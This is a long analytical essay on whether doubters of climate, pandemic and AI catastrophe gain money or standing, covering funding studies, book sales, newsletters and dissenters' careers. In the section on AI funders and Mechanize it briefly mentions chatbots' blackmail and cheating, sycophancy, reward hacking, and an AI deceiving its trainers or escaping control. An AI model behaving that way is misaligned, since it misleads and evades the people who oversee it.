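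Jacques and colleagues conclude that skepticism is a tactic of an "elite-driven counter-movement". The numbers fit that account but don't show that money changed anyone's view. A physicist who already doubted global warming would have been more welcome at a conservative think tank than in most university departments. Some authors may also have become affiliated with a think tank because of their book.

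Dunlap and Jacques returned to the subject in 2013 with a study of climate books alone, described in CJR's *Attack of the climate-denial books* (2013). They found 108 books, published from 1982 to 2010, that rejected the evidence on warming, its human causes or its harms. Of these, 72% had a verifiable link to a conservative think tank. The share was nearly 90% for books from publishing houses and about 40% for the 33 self-published books.

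That leaves about 20 people who seem to have published a book against climate science without think-tank backing. Authors who self-publish usually pay for it, so some of these skeptics probably spent money to be heard. Many had no scientific training and often relied on books by authors who had think-tank ties. Think tanks could therefore influence what these amateurs wrote without paying them.

Dunlap told CJR that the books recycle "zombie arguments" because they don't have to go through peer review. This is a fair complaint about a book presented as science, but few trade publishers send any book for peer review, including books that warn of disaster.

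How much readers spent on the books is unclear. Several were bestsellers among climate books on Amazon, but a book can lead a small category without selling many copies. Think tanks and conservative book clubs also sold them. Half of the 108 books appeared between 2005 and 2010, and Dunlap and Jacques describe an "explosion" after 2007, the year Al Gore's film won an Academy Award and Gore and the IPCC won the Nobel Peace Prize. The timing suggests that alarm about the climate created a market for replies, or at least persuaded sponsors that replies were needed.

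Neither study counted books that warn of the risks. A professor with a foundation grant, or a campaigner on the staff of Greenpeace, would have a link to a patron by much the same definition. The figure for skeptical books would look striking if 20% of the books that warn of the risks had such links, but ordinary if 90% did. The two studies show who supports skeptical authors, but not whether skepticism attracts more support than alarm.

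### How two AI books sold

A comparison of AI books must first distinguish doubt that AI is as useful as its makers claim from doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. The two often go together, since a weak AI system is unlikely to overpower people, but a person can hold either one alone.

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly criticizes software that claims to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *FAQ about the book and our writing*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are broadly positive about generative AI in the long run and consider it useful to essentially every knowledge worker. They also reject "both apocalyptic and utopian narratives". On its page for the book, Penguin lists an explanation of why AI isn't an existential risk as one of several topics, so some readers may have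 bought the book to learn about something else, such as hiring software, rather than for reassurance about extinction.

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is much more hostile to the technology and treats talk of doom as another form of hype. No figure for its advance or sales has turned up, so it can't be included in the comparison.

The obvious book on the alarm side is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on September 16, 2025. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight on the hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. That seems far better than an academic book about bad software could expect to do.

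The sales were closer than the rankings suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor reported about 8,000 copies sold in roughly the first week. No published first-week total for *If Anyone Builds It* has turned up, but figures from BookScan, which tracks printed-book sales at most American retailers, set an upper limit. The book wasn't among the ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the launch week, and David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth.

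The list for the following week, in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), gives McCullough's total as 15,205 copies, of which 5,988 were from that week. McCullough's book had therefore sold at most

15,205 − 5,988 = 9,217

copies in the week when it was ninth. *If Anyone Builds It* ranked lower, so it must have sold fewer. In its second week it was not in the top 25, where the last book sold 3,694 copies. Charlie Sheen's memoir outsold it in both weeks.

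| | *AI Snake Oil* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| First week or so | About 8,000 copies | Fewer than 9,217 hardcovers |
| Second week | Not known | Fewer than 3,694 hardcovers |
| Source of the figure | The book's authors | BookScan |
| Bestseller placing | None reported | Seventh and eighth on two *Times* lists |

BookScan leaves out e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, so total sales of *If Anyone Builds It* could have been well above these limits. The figure for *AI Snake Oil* may include formats that BookScan doesn't count. Still, the evidence doesn't show that *If Anyone Builds It* sold several times as many copies at launch as *AI Snake Oil*.

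The *Times* ranking is also more consistent with BookScan than it looks. The newspaper lists advice and how-to books separately, so the cookbooks and self-help books that took several places in BookScan's top ten were not eligible for this ranking.

Supporters also worked for that ranking. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares announced the book months ahead and encouraged people to preorder it, since preorders count toward a book's rank when it comes out. *chanamessinger's Shortform* repeated a figure of around 5,000 preorders from a question-and-answer session before the launch. If that is right, preorders made up at least half of the first week's hardcover sales. Many of these buyers probably already had the fears the book describes, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many other people would pay for a frightening book.

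Narayanan and Kapoor also promoted their book, together giving about 50 talks, interviews and podcasts in a couple of months. The book helped their reputation too. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* says that *Nature* named it one of the ten best books of 2024, and that Bloomberg and *Forbes* also put it on their lists. *The New Yorker* and Audible did the same for *If Anyone Builds It*, so both sides received this kind of recognition within a year or so of publication. Sales of either book may have changed considerably since the alarm of September 2026.

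**What the authors may have earned.** Neither pair of authors has published an advance. American publishers commonly pay royalties of 10% of the cover price on the first 5,000 hardcovers, 12.5% on the next 5,000, and 15% after that. A $30 hardcover that sold 10,000 copies on those terms would earn

5,000 × $3.00 + 5,000 × $3.75 = $33,750,

which two coauthors would have to share, usually after paying an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor began writing in mid-2022 and submitted the final manuscript in January 2024, so this would be poor pay for the work. A big advance changes the sum, but most of the money in this debate has to come from somewhere other than bookshops.

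*If Anyone Builds It* seems to have lost money. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) says that the costs of producing and promoting the book have "far exceeded any income", and that it expects no net income from sales. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned beforehand that they would earn nothing from the book unless it did far better than they expected. MIRI could afford this because it has donors, and its aim was to influence politicians and the public.

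### Newsletters

Newsletters can pay better than books, because a reader who likes one may pay for it every year. The income is

number of subscribers × share who pay × yearly price,

minus about 10% for Substack, the company that hosts many of them, and a card fee. Most writers publish only the first number, if any. Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter that he and Narayanan started while writing the book, lists over 61,000 subscribers. If 5% of them paid $80 a year, it would take in $244,000 before fees. If nobody paid, it would take in nothing and still be a fine way to sell a book. Gary Marcus's newsletter has the same problem as evidence, since a request to subscribe doesn't show how many people paid.

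The clearest estimate of a catastrophe skeptic's revenue is for Alex Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter who argued in 2020 that officials and the press were exaggerating the danger of COVID-19. He later attacked the vaccines. In January 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online misinformation, estimated that his newsletter brought in at least $1.2 million a year, equivalent to 20,000 subscribers paying $60 each. The group estimated that five newsletters by opponents of vaccination, including Berenson's, together brought in at least $2.5 million a year.

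The center was trying to embarrass Substack into dropping these writers, but its method was simple and probably gives a reasonable lower bound on their earnings. It chose some of the most successful writers, so the figures show how much a few pandemic skeptics could earn, not what a typical one earned. By 2022, Berenson's subscribers were largely paying for attacks on vaccines. A person can distrust a vaccine without thinking the disease is mild, so not all of the $1.2 million was a reward for skepticism about the pandemic.

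Twitter had banned Berenson in August 2021, which may have helped his newsletter, since followers who wanted to keep reading him had to go elsewhere. A penalty on one platform can increase income from another, at least for someone who is already famous.

On the alarm side, Scott Alexander disclosed in 2021 that Substack had offered an advance of $250,000 for a first year of writing there. Alexander was already a well-known blogger who wrote mostly about psychiatry, science and politics and had worried about AI for years, so the offer can hardly be counted as payment for predicting catastrophe. Newsletter income is generally hard to attribute to a particular opinion, because subscribers pay for a writer and only some of them care about any one view.

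### The dispute over a billion dollars

The best-known figure for the funding of climate skeptics comes from *Institutionalizing delay*, a 2014 study by the sociologist Robert Brulle, then at Drexel University. Brulle identified 118 organizations in what he called the climate change counter-movement and found tax records for 91 of them. From 2003 to 2010, those 91 had a combined income of about $7.2 billion, or just over $900 million a year.

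*The Guardian* reported this under a headline saying that conservative groups spend $1 billion a year fighting action on climate change. It later changed the headline to "up to $1bn". But Brulle had counted all the organizations' income, including money they saved and money they spent on work about taxes, welfare or any other subject. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* noted that much of the money did not go to climate-related work.

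The angriest reply is Capital Research Center's *Climate Dollars*, published in 2017. The center is one of the 91 groups and acknowledges receiving money from Exxon and from philanthropies connected with the Koch family. *Climate Dollars* points out that one rural electricity cooperative in Colorado accounts for more than 21% of the total. It also says that some groups don't belong on the list, such as the American Enterprise Institute, whose scholars have argued for a carbon tax.

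The center made its own estimate by talking to the organizations and reviewing their tax filings, annual reports, web pages and press coverage. It estimated that at most 5 to 6% of their 2010 spending of $1.34 billion went to engaging the public about climate science. That is between $67 million and $80 million, although the center rounds it up to $0.1 billion. By its count, the same groups had an income of $1.51 billion that year, so estimates of the money available to skeptics differ by a factor of about 20.

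The 5 to 6% figure understates what opponents of climate policy can draw on, because it excludes arguments about the cost of carbon taxes and regulation. It comes closer than the higher figure to measuring the rewards for skepticism about the catastrophe itself, though it comes from an interested party and the center calls it "an imperfect estimate".

The center then compared the two sides by counting whole incomes, the method it had just criticized. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, had made the same kind of comparison in 2011.

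| Year | Counted by | Opponents of climate action | Environmental groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nisbet | $907 million | $1.7 billion |
| 2010 | Capital Research Center | $1.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2014 | Capital Research Center | $1.7 billion | $4.6 billion |

When Nisbet's study appeared, Brulle objected that environmental groups spend little of their funding on politics, and he had his name removed as a reviewer. The objection is a good one, because a group that spends its money buying wetlands isn't paying anyone to raise the alarm. Six years later, the Capital Research Center made almost the same objection to Brulle's own study, which used the same method.

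The center adds that the US government spent more than $166 billion on climate change from 1993 to 2014. That is far more than any other sum in the dispute, but it includes spending on satellites and energy technology. Whether a grant to measure sea ice rewards alarm depends on what would happen to a scientist who reported that the ice was fine.

In CSSN's *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle and colleagues updated the study and reported that the organizations' income rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, averaging $616 million a year. Even the 2018 figure is below the earlier study's average of $900 million a year for 2003 to 2010. The totals evidently depend heavily on which organizations are counted.

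About 74% of the contributions in the update came from donors whom the researchers couldn't identify. Brulle told Inside Philanthropy, in *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, that he suspects rich individuals wrote large checks but has "no idea". It is hard to say what these unidentified donors wanted. Some may have cared mainly about tax cuts and never thought about the climate.

None of these totals shows what an individual skeptic received. The money pays for think tank staff who, as Brulle told Scientific American, publish books, testify to Congress, make speeches and talk to newspapers. He said the environmental movement had no equivalent think tanks. A skeptic with little chance of a university post could get a salary and a public platform from a think tank, while someone who accepted the consensus could more easily get both from a university. The think tanks may therefore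 have made skepticism a possible career without making it pay better than accepting the consensus.

### Who pays in the AI debate

Donors also fund groups that warn about AI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Soon afterwards MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. These gifts total about $16.3 million and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. On the royalty terms above, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to sell about 2.2 million copies of their book to earn as much as Moskovitz gave. Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* sold about that many between January and late September 2025.

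The donations fund an organization that spent about $7.1 million in 2025, so they don't measure anyone's personal gain. MIRI also took a risk by changing its message. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, and when it began the 2025 fundraiser it didn't know how many of its old donors would pay for a public campaign. The fundraiser had reached 57% of its $6 million target before the two large gifts arrived. This order of events suggests that MIRI chose to raise the alarm before it found the money, though its leaders could have guessed that rich people who feared AI would help.

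There seems to be no nonprofit of similar size whose main purpose is to argue that AI won't cause human extinction. People who profit from AI have put their money into elections. Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation, was announced in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, in February 2026. The safety side can outspend the industry side in a single race, as it did in Alex Bores's New York primary. But networks like these spend most of their money on advertising and campaign staff, and professors who consider extinction unlikely get none of it.

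**Mechanize.** People who own part of an AI company have a more direct stake. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize in 2025, open their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book with "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." If the book is right, governments should shut down work like Mechanize's, so the founders had more to lose than an ordinary reviewer if the public believed it.

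The founders argue that very capable AI will be manageable. Their business of automating jobs depends on such AI, so they can't reassure people by calling the technology weak. Yudkowsky and Soares offer chatbots' blackmail, cheating and antisemitism as signs of alien drives, but the founders reply in their essay that these are all familiar human behaviors. The founders say developers have made AI more controllable by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, and they expect developers to be able to continue doing so. They accept that some future risks are plausible, such as "sycophantic behavior and reward hacking", meaning flattery and gaming the measure of success.

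A cynic could call it convenient that Mechanize's founders expect AI to be strong enough to sell and safe enough to permit. At least in Barnett's case, selection explains this better than a change of mind does. He was publicly disputing some of Yudkowsky's arguments in 2023, well before Mechanize existed. All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about AI risk. People who think powerful AI will go well are more likely to start a company that tries to speed it up, and the company then gives them a further reason not to reconsider.

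**Prizes for changing a funder's mind.** Some funders worried about catastrophic risk have offered to pay for arguments that they are wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe from a misaligned AI at 15%, assuming that somebody built human-level AI by 2070, and would pay for good arguments that the risk was higher or lower. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest was due to close, and the large prizes were cancelled.

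Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna largely funded, ran a smaller contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six entries. Two entries won first prizes of $50,000 each. In one, Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI would suddenly escape its makers' control as it grew more capable. In the other, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that an AI would, by default, have a less than 1% chance of deceiving its trainers about its goals.

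These awards are good evidence that a skeptic could get money from worried people. The winners had to impress judges who were inclined to disagree with them, which is harder than pleasing a sponsor who already agrees. The judges didn't endorse every conclusion they rewarded, and a writer can argue that AI will arrive late without arguing that it will be harmless. Moskovitz also later gave MIRI about 44 times what the whole contest cost. A prize is paid once, after the work is finished, so a young researcher with doubts would still have needed a job while writing the essay.

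## Careers of climate and pandemic dissenters

In the best-known careers, dissenters lost standing among their peers and gained it among political allies, and the gains depended heavily on who was in power. A scientist can lose the respect of colleagues in one decade and run a government agency in the next, so whether dissent seems to have helped a career depends partly on when that career is assessed.

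### Bjørn Lomborg

Bjørn Lomborg was teaching statistics at Aarhus University in Denmark, and was little known abroad, when Cambridge University Press published his book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* in 2001. He accepted that humans were warming the planet, but argued that most environmental problems were shrinking and that deep cuts in emissions would cost more than they were worth.

*The Skeptical Environmentalist* made Bjørn Lomborg famous and drew a quick backlash. In January 2002, *Scientific American* gave four scientists 11 pages to rebut it. The next month, Denmark's new center-right government put him in charge of a new Environmental Assessment Institute.

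Three complaints soon reached the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, a public body that investigates research misconduct. The committees' *Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg* (2003) held that the book, judged objectively, was scientifically dishonest because its evidence was one-sided. They did not find that Lomborg had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence, which a full finding of misconduct also required. Lomborg said at first that he might lose his job over the ruling, according to Times Higher Education's *Green sceptic retains his job* (2003), but he kept it with the prime minister's backing.

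In December 2003 the Danish science ministry overturned the committees' ruling against Lomborg. Reason's *Skeptical Environmentalist Vindicated* quotes the ministry's complaint that the committees had "not documented" where he had been biased in choosing data. ORI's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004) reports that the committees decided in March 2004 not to resume the case. Lomborg's supporters called this vindication. It vindicated him on procedure, but the ministry had not decided whether he was right about forests or the climate.

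Lomborg's peers were also divided. Nearly 300 Danish academics, mostly social scientists, signed a petition criticizing the committees' ruling, while more than 600 others, mostly in medicine and the natural sciences, signed one supporting the committees. His standing therefore fell most in the fields he was writing about.

The ruling may even have helped Lomborg among his allies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, gave him its 2003 award named after Julian Simon, the economist who won a bet against the doomsayer Paul Ehrlich. *The Skeptical Environmentalist Vindicated* (Ebell, 2004), written for the institute, called the ruling's reversal good news for "anyone who dares to challenge eco-alarmist dogma". *Time* named Lomborg one of the world's 100 most influential people in 2004.

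Lomborg then built a career around the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that asks economists to rank solutions to the world's problems by their costs and benefits. The Danish government helped fund it until 2012, when a new center-left government ended the funding. In 2015 Australia's conservative government offered 4 million Australian dollars for a similar center at the University of Western Australia. The university accepted, then withdrew within weeks because its staff and students objected.

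### Judith Curry

Curry's career is in some ways more informative, because she changed sides. In 2005, while running the school of earth and atmospheric sciences at Georgia Tech, she and three colleagues reported that the number of the strongest hurricanes had nearly doubled in 35 years. The paper appeared a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Environmentalists welcomed it and skeptics attacked it.

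After hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia in 2009, Judith Curry urged climate scientists to be more open about uncertainty and to engage with their critics. She started a blog, and in 2010 *Scientific American* profiled her under the headline "Climate Heretic". Republicans in Congress invited her to testify. Curry has said that her public profile put off universities that might have hired her for a senior post, though they may have had other reasons.

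Judith Curry resigned her tenured position on January 1, 2017, citing the "craziness" of climate science, according to DeSmog's *Judith Curry*. She and Peter Webster had founded a weather and climate forecasting company in 2006, before her break with her colleagues. The company's income therefore isn't a reward for skepticism, but it probably made leaving easier.

For the next eight years, until the federal government asked for her help, Curry had a company and a blog with a loyal audience. A small academic publisher released her book on climate uncertainty in 2023. During these years she had much less standing among climate scientists than in 2005.

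### The Energy Department's climate working group

In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former head of a fracking company, chose five people to review climate science. They were Curry; John Christy and Roy Spencer, who maintain a satellite temperature record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked in Barack Obama's Energy Department; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. In a foreword reproduced by Curry (2025), Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts". All five were already well known for questioning mainstream climate science or policy.

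Five climate skeptics gained a hearing for their views just after the government dismissed more than 400 mainstream scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, the country's main report on the effects of warming (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026).

The five published their report in July 2025. They wrote that warming from carbon dioxide "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, a 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Much of US climate regulation depends on that finding.

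Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University led more than 85 scientists in writing a 459-page rebuttal. The epidemiologist Kristie Ebi told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*) that the five had correctly cited her work showing that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but ignored her results on nutrition. In experiments with doubled carbon dioxide, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10% and the B vitamins by about 30%. This criticism is serious because the report would leave readers thinking the research is better news than it is.

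The Energy Department also received more than 2,300 public comments. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) called most of those she had read "non-substantive".

Two environmental groups sued in August 2025 under a law that requires federal advisory committees to hold public meetings and keep open records. Wright disbanded the working group on September 3, apparently to make the lawsuit moot. On the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2025) called the episode a farce in *DOE CWG Report "Moot"?* because nobody would now answer the comments. The judge still ruled on the case. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that no reasonable jury could see the report as just a review of the literature, and in January 2026 he declared that the law had applied to the group. The group's records showed at least 18 secret meetings. But he did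 not stop the department from using the report or keeping it online.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026. In a footnote to the final rule, the agency said it was not relying on the DoE report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters." McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, denies that the government abandoned the group's work. He says the EPA neither accepted nor rejected it, because the agency had concluded that it had no authority to rule on climate science. That was the legal basis of the repeal, but he omits the commenters' concerns, which the agency gave as a reason for not relying on the report. The National Academies of Sciences had meanwhile published a report finding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

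McKitrick's post also lists the drawbacks of being chosen. The court ordered the release of the members' drafts and private emails, and he complains that a hostile newsletter quoted one of his emails without the part that explained it. He says that court-imposed conditions kept the five from answering their critics as a group or publishing a revision. He also argues that their process was more open than the IPCC's, since the public could comment on the draft and read everyone else's comments. His point is fair, but it concerns the period after publication, and the judge objected to what happened earlier.

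The report was still in political use in February 2026, when Florida's government cited it to question the "so-called climate crisis" (Aton and Waldman, 2026, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*). A final edition may also appear. In November 2026, one of the report's authors told Dessler that they had a revised version responding to criticism. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix Is Still In*, says scientists will consider it a sham unless a neutral editor checks the replies, as journals and the IPCC require.

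Dessler also called the five "the gold standard of climate skepticism", and said that very few credible scientists take their side. He meant this as an insult to the movement, but it helps to explain why Wright chose them, since a government that wants credentialed climate skeptics has few to choose from. Christy and Spencer have both worked in Huntsville for decades, so dissent doesn't always end a university career.

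### The Great Barrington authors

Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya signed the Great Barrington Declaration on October 4, 2020, calling their plan "focused protection". Nursing homes would use staff who had already recovered from COVID-19 and would test visitors frequently, and retired people would have groceries delivered. Schools, restaurants and workplaces would reopen for everyone at low risk, and infections among them would gradually build immunity in the population. Many epidemiologists replied that nobody could isolate the old and sick from a virus spreading freely among their caregivers.

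The three met the US health secretary, Alex Azar, the day after they signed. Three days later, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, emailed Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious-disease institute. Collins called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. Fauci publicly called their idea nonsense.

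**Jay Bhattacharya.** Bhattacharya kept his professorship at Stanford, though he has described the atmosphere there as hostile. Internal records later showed that Twitter had put his account on a list that kept his posts from trending. He also gained admirers on the political right, and an academic society gave him a medal for intellectual freedom in 2024. In March 2025 the Senate voted 53 to 47 to confirm him as director of the NIH, the job Collins had held when he wrote the email.

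By July 2026 Bhattacharya was also acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and he used the position to accuse Fauci of abusing power during the pandemic (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"*, 2026). Erica Schwartz has since become CDC director and spoke in that role in November (Gliadkovskaya, *Restoring trust*, 2026). Bhattacharya, whom officials once dismissed as fringe, still runs the NIH and influences which researchers get money. On November 16 he appointed a permanent head of Fauci's old institute, which has a budget of $6.56 billion (Newsroom America, *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID*, 2026). He has also proposed new funding for young scientists (Etzel, *NIH director proposes overhaul of research to boost public trust*, 2026).

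Martin Kulldorff says the CDC dropped him from a vaccine-safety group in 2021 after he objected to a pause in the use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. If so, he was penalized for favoring more vaccination. Later that year, a Harvard-affiliated hospital dismissed him for refusing a COVID-19 vaccine, which he said he didn't need because he had already had the disease. In 2024 he announced that Harvard had also ended his appointment. Hospitals dismissed many employees who refused the vaccine but had never written a declaration against lockdowns, so his dissent may not have been why he lost his hospital job.

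Kulldorff's career also changed with the government. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones, including Kulldorff, who chaired the committee. That December Kulldorff moved to a senior science post in the health department.

**Sunetra Gupta.** Gupta, who cowrote the same declaration, remained a professor at Oxford. She met Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, in September 2020, before it was published, but has not had a government career comparable to her coauthors'. The Conservatives, who governed Britain until 2024, did not follow her advice and had little reason to promote a critic of their own lockdowns.

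### John Ioannidis and his former admirers

Ioannidis had more scientific prestige to lose than any of the declaration's authors. His 2005 article "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" made him a hero to people who wanted medicine to demand better evidence. In March 2020 he wrote in the medical news outlet STAT that governments were making enormous decisions with unreliable data. To show how little anyone knew, he supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3% of those infected would die:

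330 million × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 10,000 deaths.

The United States eventually recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis had presented 10,000 as one scenario, and the same essay included another with 40 million deaths worldwide. But readers remembered the low number, which he leaned toward in his argument.

The following month he coauthored a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, with Bhattacharya. The researchers estimated that infections were at least 50 times as common as confirmed cases, which implied a much lower death rate. Statisticians objected that the researchers had recruited volunteers partly through Facebook, where people who suspected they had been ill were more likely to respond. The test also had false positives, which can make up much of the total when few people have had a disease. If 1.5% of people test positive and the test wrongly flags 1% of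 the uninfected, about two-thirds of the positives are false. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the researchers owed everyone an apology.

The errors hurt Ioannidis because they were the kinds he had taught other people to look for. Bloggers and researchers who had cited him for years now used him as a warning. BuzzFeed News reported that the founder of the airline JetBlue, who opposed lockdowns, had given money toward the study, though the sum was only $5,000 and went to Stanford. Ioannidis kept his chair there and continued to publish prolifically, and his work included the 2022 comparison of the declaration's signatories with their opponents. His citations held up better than his reputation. Some of the criticism concerned plain mistakes, so not all of it should be counted as a penalty for dissent.

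### "In Covid's Wake"

The best-known academic defense of the dissenters is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), in which the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that universities, journalists and health officials closed off debate too early. They start from plans written before 2020, in which governments and health organizations doubted that closing schools and businesses for long periods would work. Officials then adopted such measures within weeks and treated people who repeated the old doubts as dangerous. Macedo and Lee use Collins's email as a leading example.

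They also compare American states and find that, before vaccines arrived, those with stricter and longer restrictions did not have clearly lower death rates from COVID-19. If they are right, the dissenters had a reasonable case on the central question, and shutting them out deprived everyone of a useful argument.

Critics reply that a comparison of states can't settle this. Governors often tightened restrictions because an outbreak was already severe, so strict states could have many deaths even if the restrictions prevented some. People in states with loose rules also stayed home by choice. And delaying infections was worth more than anyone could be sure of in October 2020, because a vaccine trial succeeded a month later.

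Another objection is that nobody shut out the scientists behind the declaration. They met the health secretary within a day, appeared on television and published in large newspapers. This is a good answer to the claim that the public never heard them, but a weaker one to Macedo and Lee, who are mainly interested in how scientific and academic institutions behaved. A cabinet member's interest does not replace a fair hearing from colleagues, and in a polarized country it can make that hearing less likely. This part of the argument also doesn't depend on the state comparison, because Collins could have been right about the epidemiology and still wrong to ask for a "take down" of people who disagreed.

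The mainstream press covered the book respectfully. By 2025 a tenured professor could apparently defend the dissenters with few repercussions, although the dissenters themselves had faced more for saying similar things five years earlier.

### Gains that depend on elections

| Person | Loss among peers | Gain among political allies |
|---|---|---|
| Lomborg | Dishonesty ruling, 2003 (later overturned) | National institute, 2002 |
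| Curry | Left her university post, 2017 | Energy Department group, 2025 |
| Bhattacharya | Called "fringe" by the NIH's director, 2020 | Director of the NIH, 2025 |
| Kulldorff | Lost his hospital post, 2021 | Vaccine committee, 2025 |
| Gupta | Called "fringe" by the NIH's director, 2020 | No comparable office |
| Ioannidis | Criticized by former admirers, 2020 | No comparable office |

The losses and gains did not always come in the same order, since Lomborg got his institute before the ruling against him. Lomborg's views stayed much the same from 2001 to 2015, while his official support rose and fell with changes of government. Bhattacharya, for his opinion of lockdowns, got a meeting with a cabinet member in 2020, nothing from the Biden administration, and one of the most important jobs in science in 2025. This is fairly good evidence that whether a dissenter gets office depends on politics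 rather than on new findings.

Politicians seem to have chosen people who already agreed with them, as the careers give little sign that anyone changed their views to win a post. Signing the Great Barrington Declaration in October 2020 would have been a poor way to seek a federal job, because President Trump, who was sympathetic to it, lost the election a month later.

People who raise the alarm can also gain office. Rochelle Walensky, an infectious-disease specialist at Harvard, signed the John Snow Memorandum, which opposed the Great Barrington Declaration. Joe Biden chose her in December 2020 to run the CDC, and she took over in January. She took office about three months after signing, compared with more than four years for Bhattacharya, but she had kept her colleagues' respect and didn't have to regain it. She was well qualified and might have gotten the job without signing the memorandum.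 As director, she said in March 2021 that she had a feeling of "impending doom" about rising infections, and she kept her post when that wave turned out to be small. She left in 2023 after much criticism from both parties.

The gains can also be insecure. In July 2026 the White House appointed Matthew Wielicki, a geologist and former assistant professor at the University of Alabama, to lead the program that produces the National Climate Assessment. This is a much bigger job than an assistant professor could normally expect, and MATR's *Trump Administration Names Climate Skeptic to Head Flagship Federal Climate Research Program* (2026) reports criticism of his qualifications. By September Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was calling for his removal (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki*, 2026). A future president could quickly dismiss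 him, and he would then have to find work among scientists who objected to his appointment.

### The dissenters nobody has heard of

These careers can't show how much dissent is rewarded on average, because only famous dissenters' careers can be followed. A junior epidemiologist who opposed school closures in 2020, lost a contract and left research would not appear in DeSmog's profiles or in records of Senate confirmation votes. Someone who dissented and suffered no consequences would be just as hard to find.

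The number of such people could reverse the answer. Suppose that dissent costs each person $50,000 in lost grants and earnings, and that five dissenters eventually gain jobs, books and fame worth $1 million each. If there are 40 dissenters in all, the average result is

(5 × $1,000,000) / 40 − $50,000 = $75,000,

a handsome gain. If there are 400, the average is a loss of $37,500. The five famous careers look exactly the same in both cases.

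The famous dissenters also had unusually secure jobs when they spoke out. Curry, Bhattacharya, Gupta and Ioannidis were all senior professors. Either junior researchers seldom dissent in public, or they do and then disappear from view. Which of these is true matters a great deal to a young scientist deciding whether to speak.

A better study would start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew how things would turn out, such as the original signatories of the declaration and the memorandum. Researchers could record each person's jobs, grants and invitations from 2020 onward, through both the Biden and Trump administrations, and compare them with those of similar scientists who signed neither. They would still miss anyone who agreed with one of the statements but was afraid to sign it.

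## Professional standing in machine-learning research

In February 2026, the computer scientist David Krueger told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that human extinction from AI had long been a "taboo topic" among researchers, who "feared for their careers" if they talked about it. Krueger was already worried in 2013, when he went to the University of Montreal to study deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI systems. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly any had thought about it. If he is right, skeptics had an advantage in those years even if nobody rewarded them, because many who disagreed with them kept quiet.

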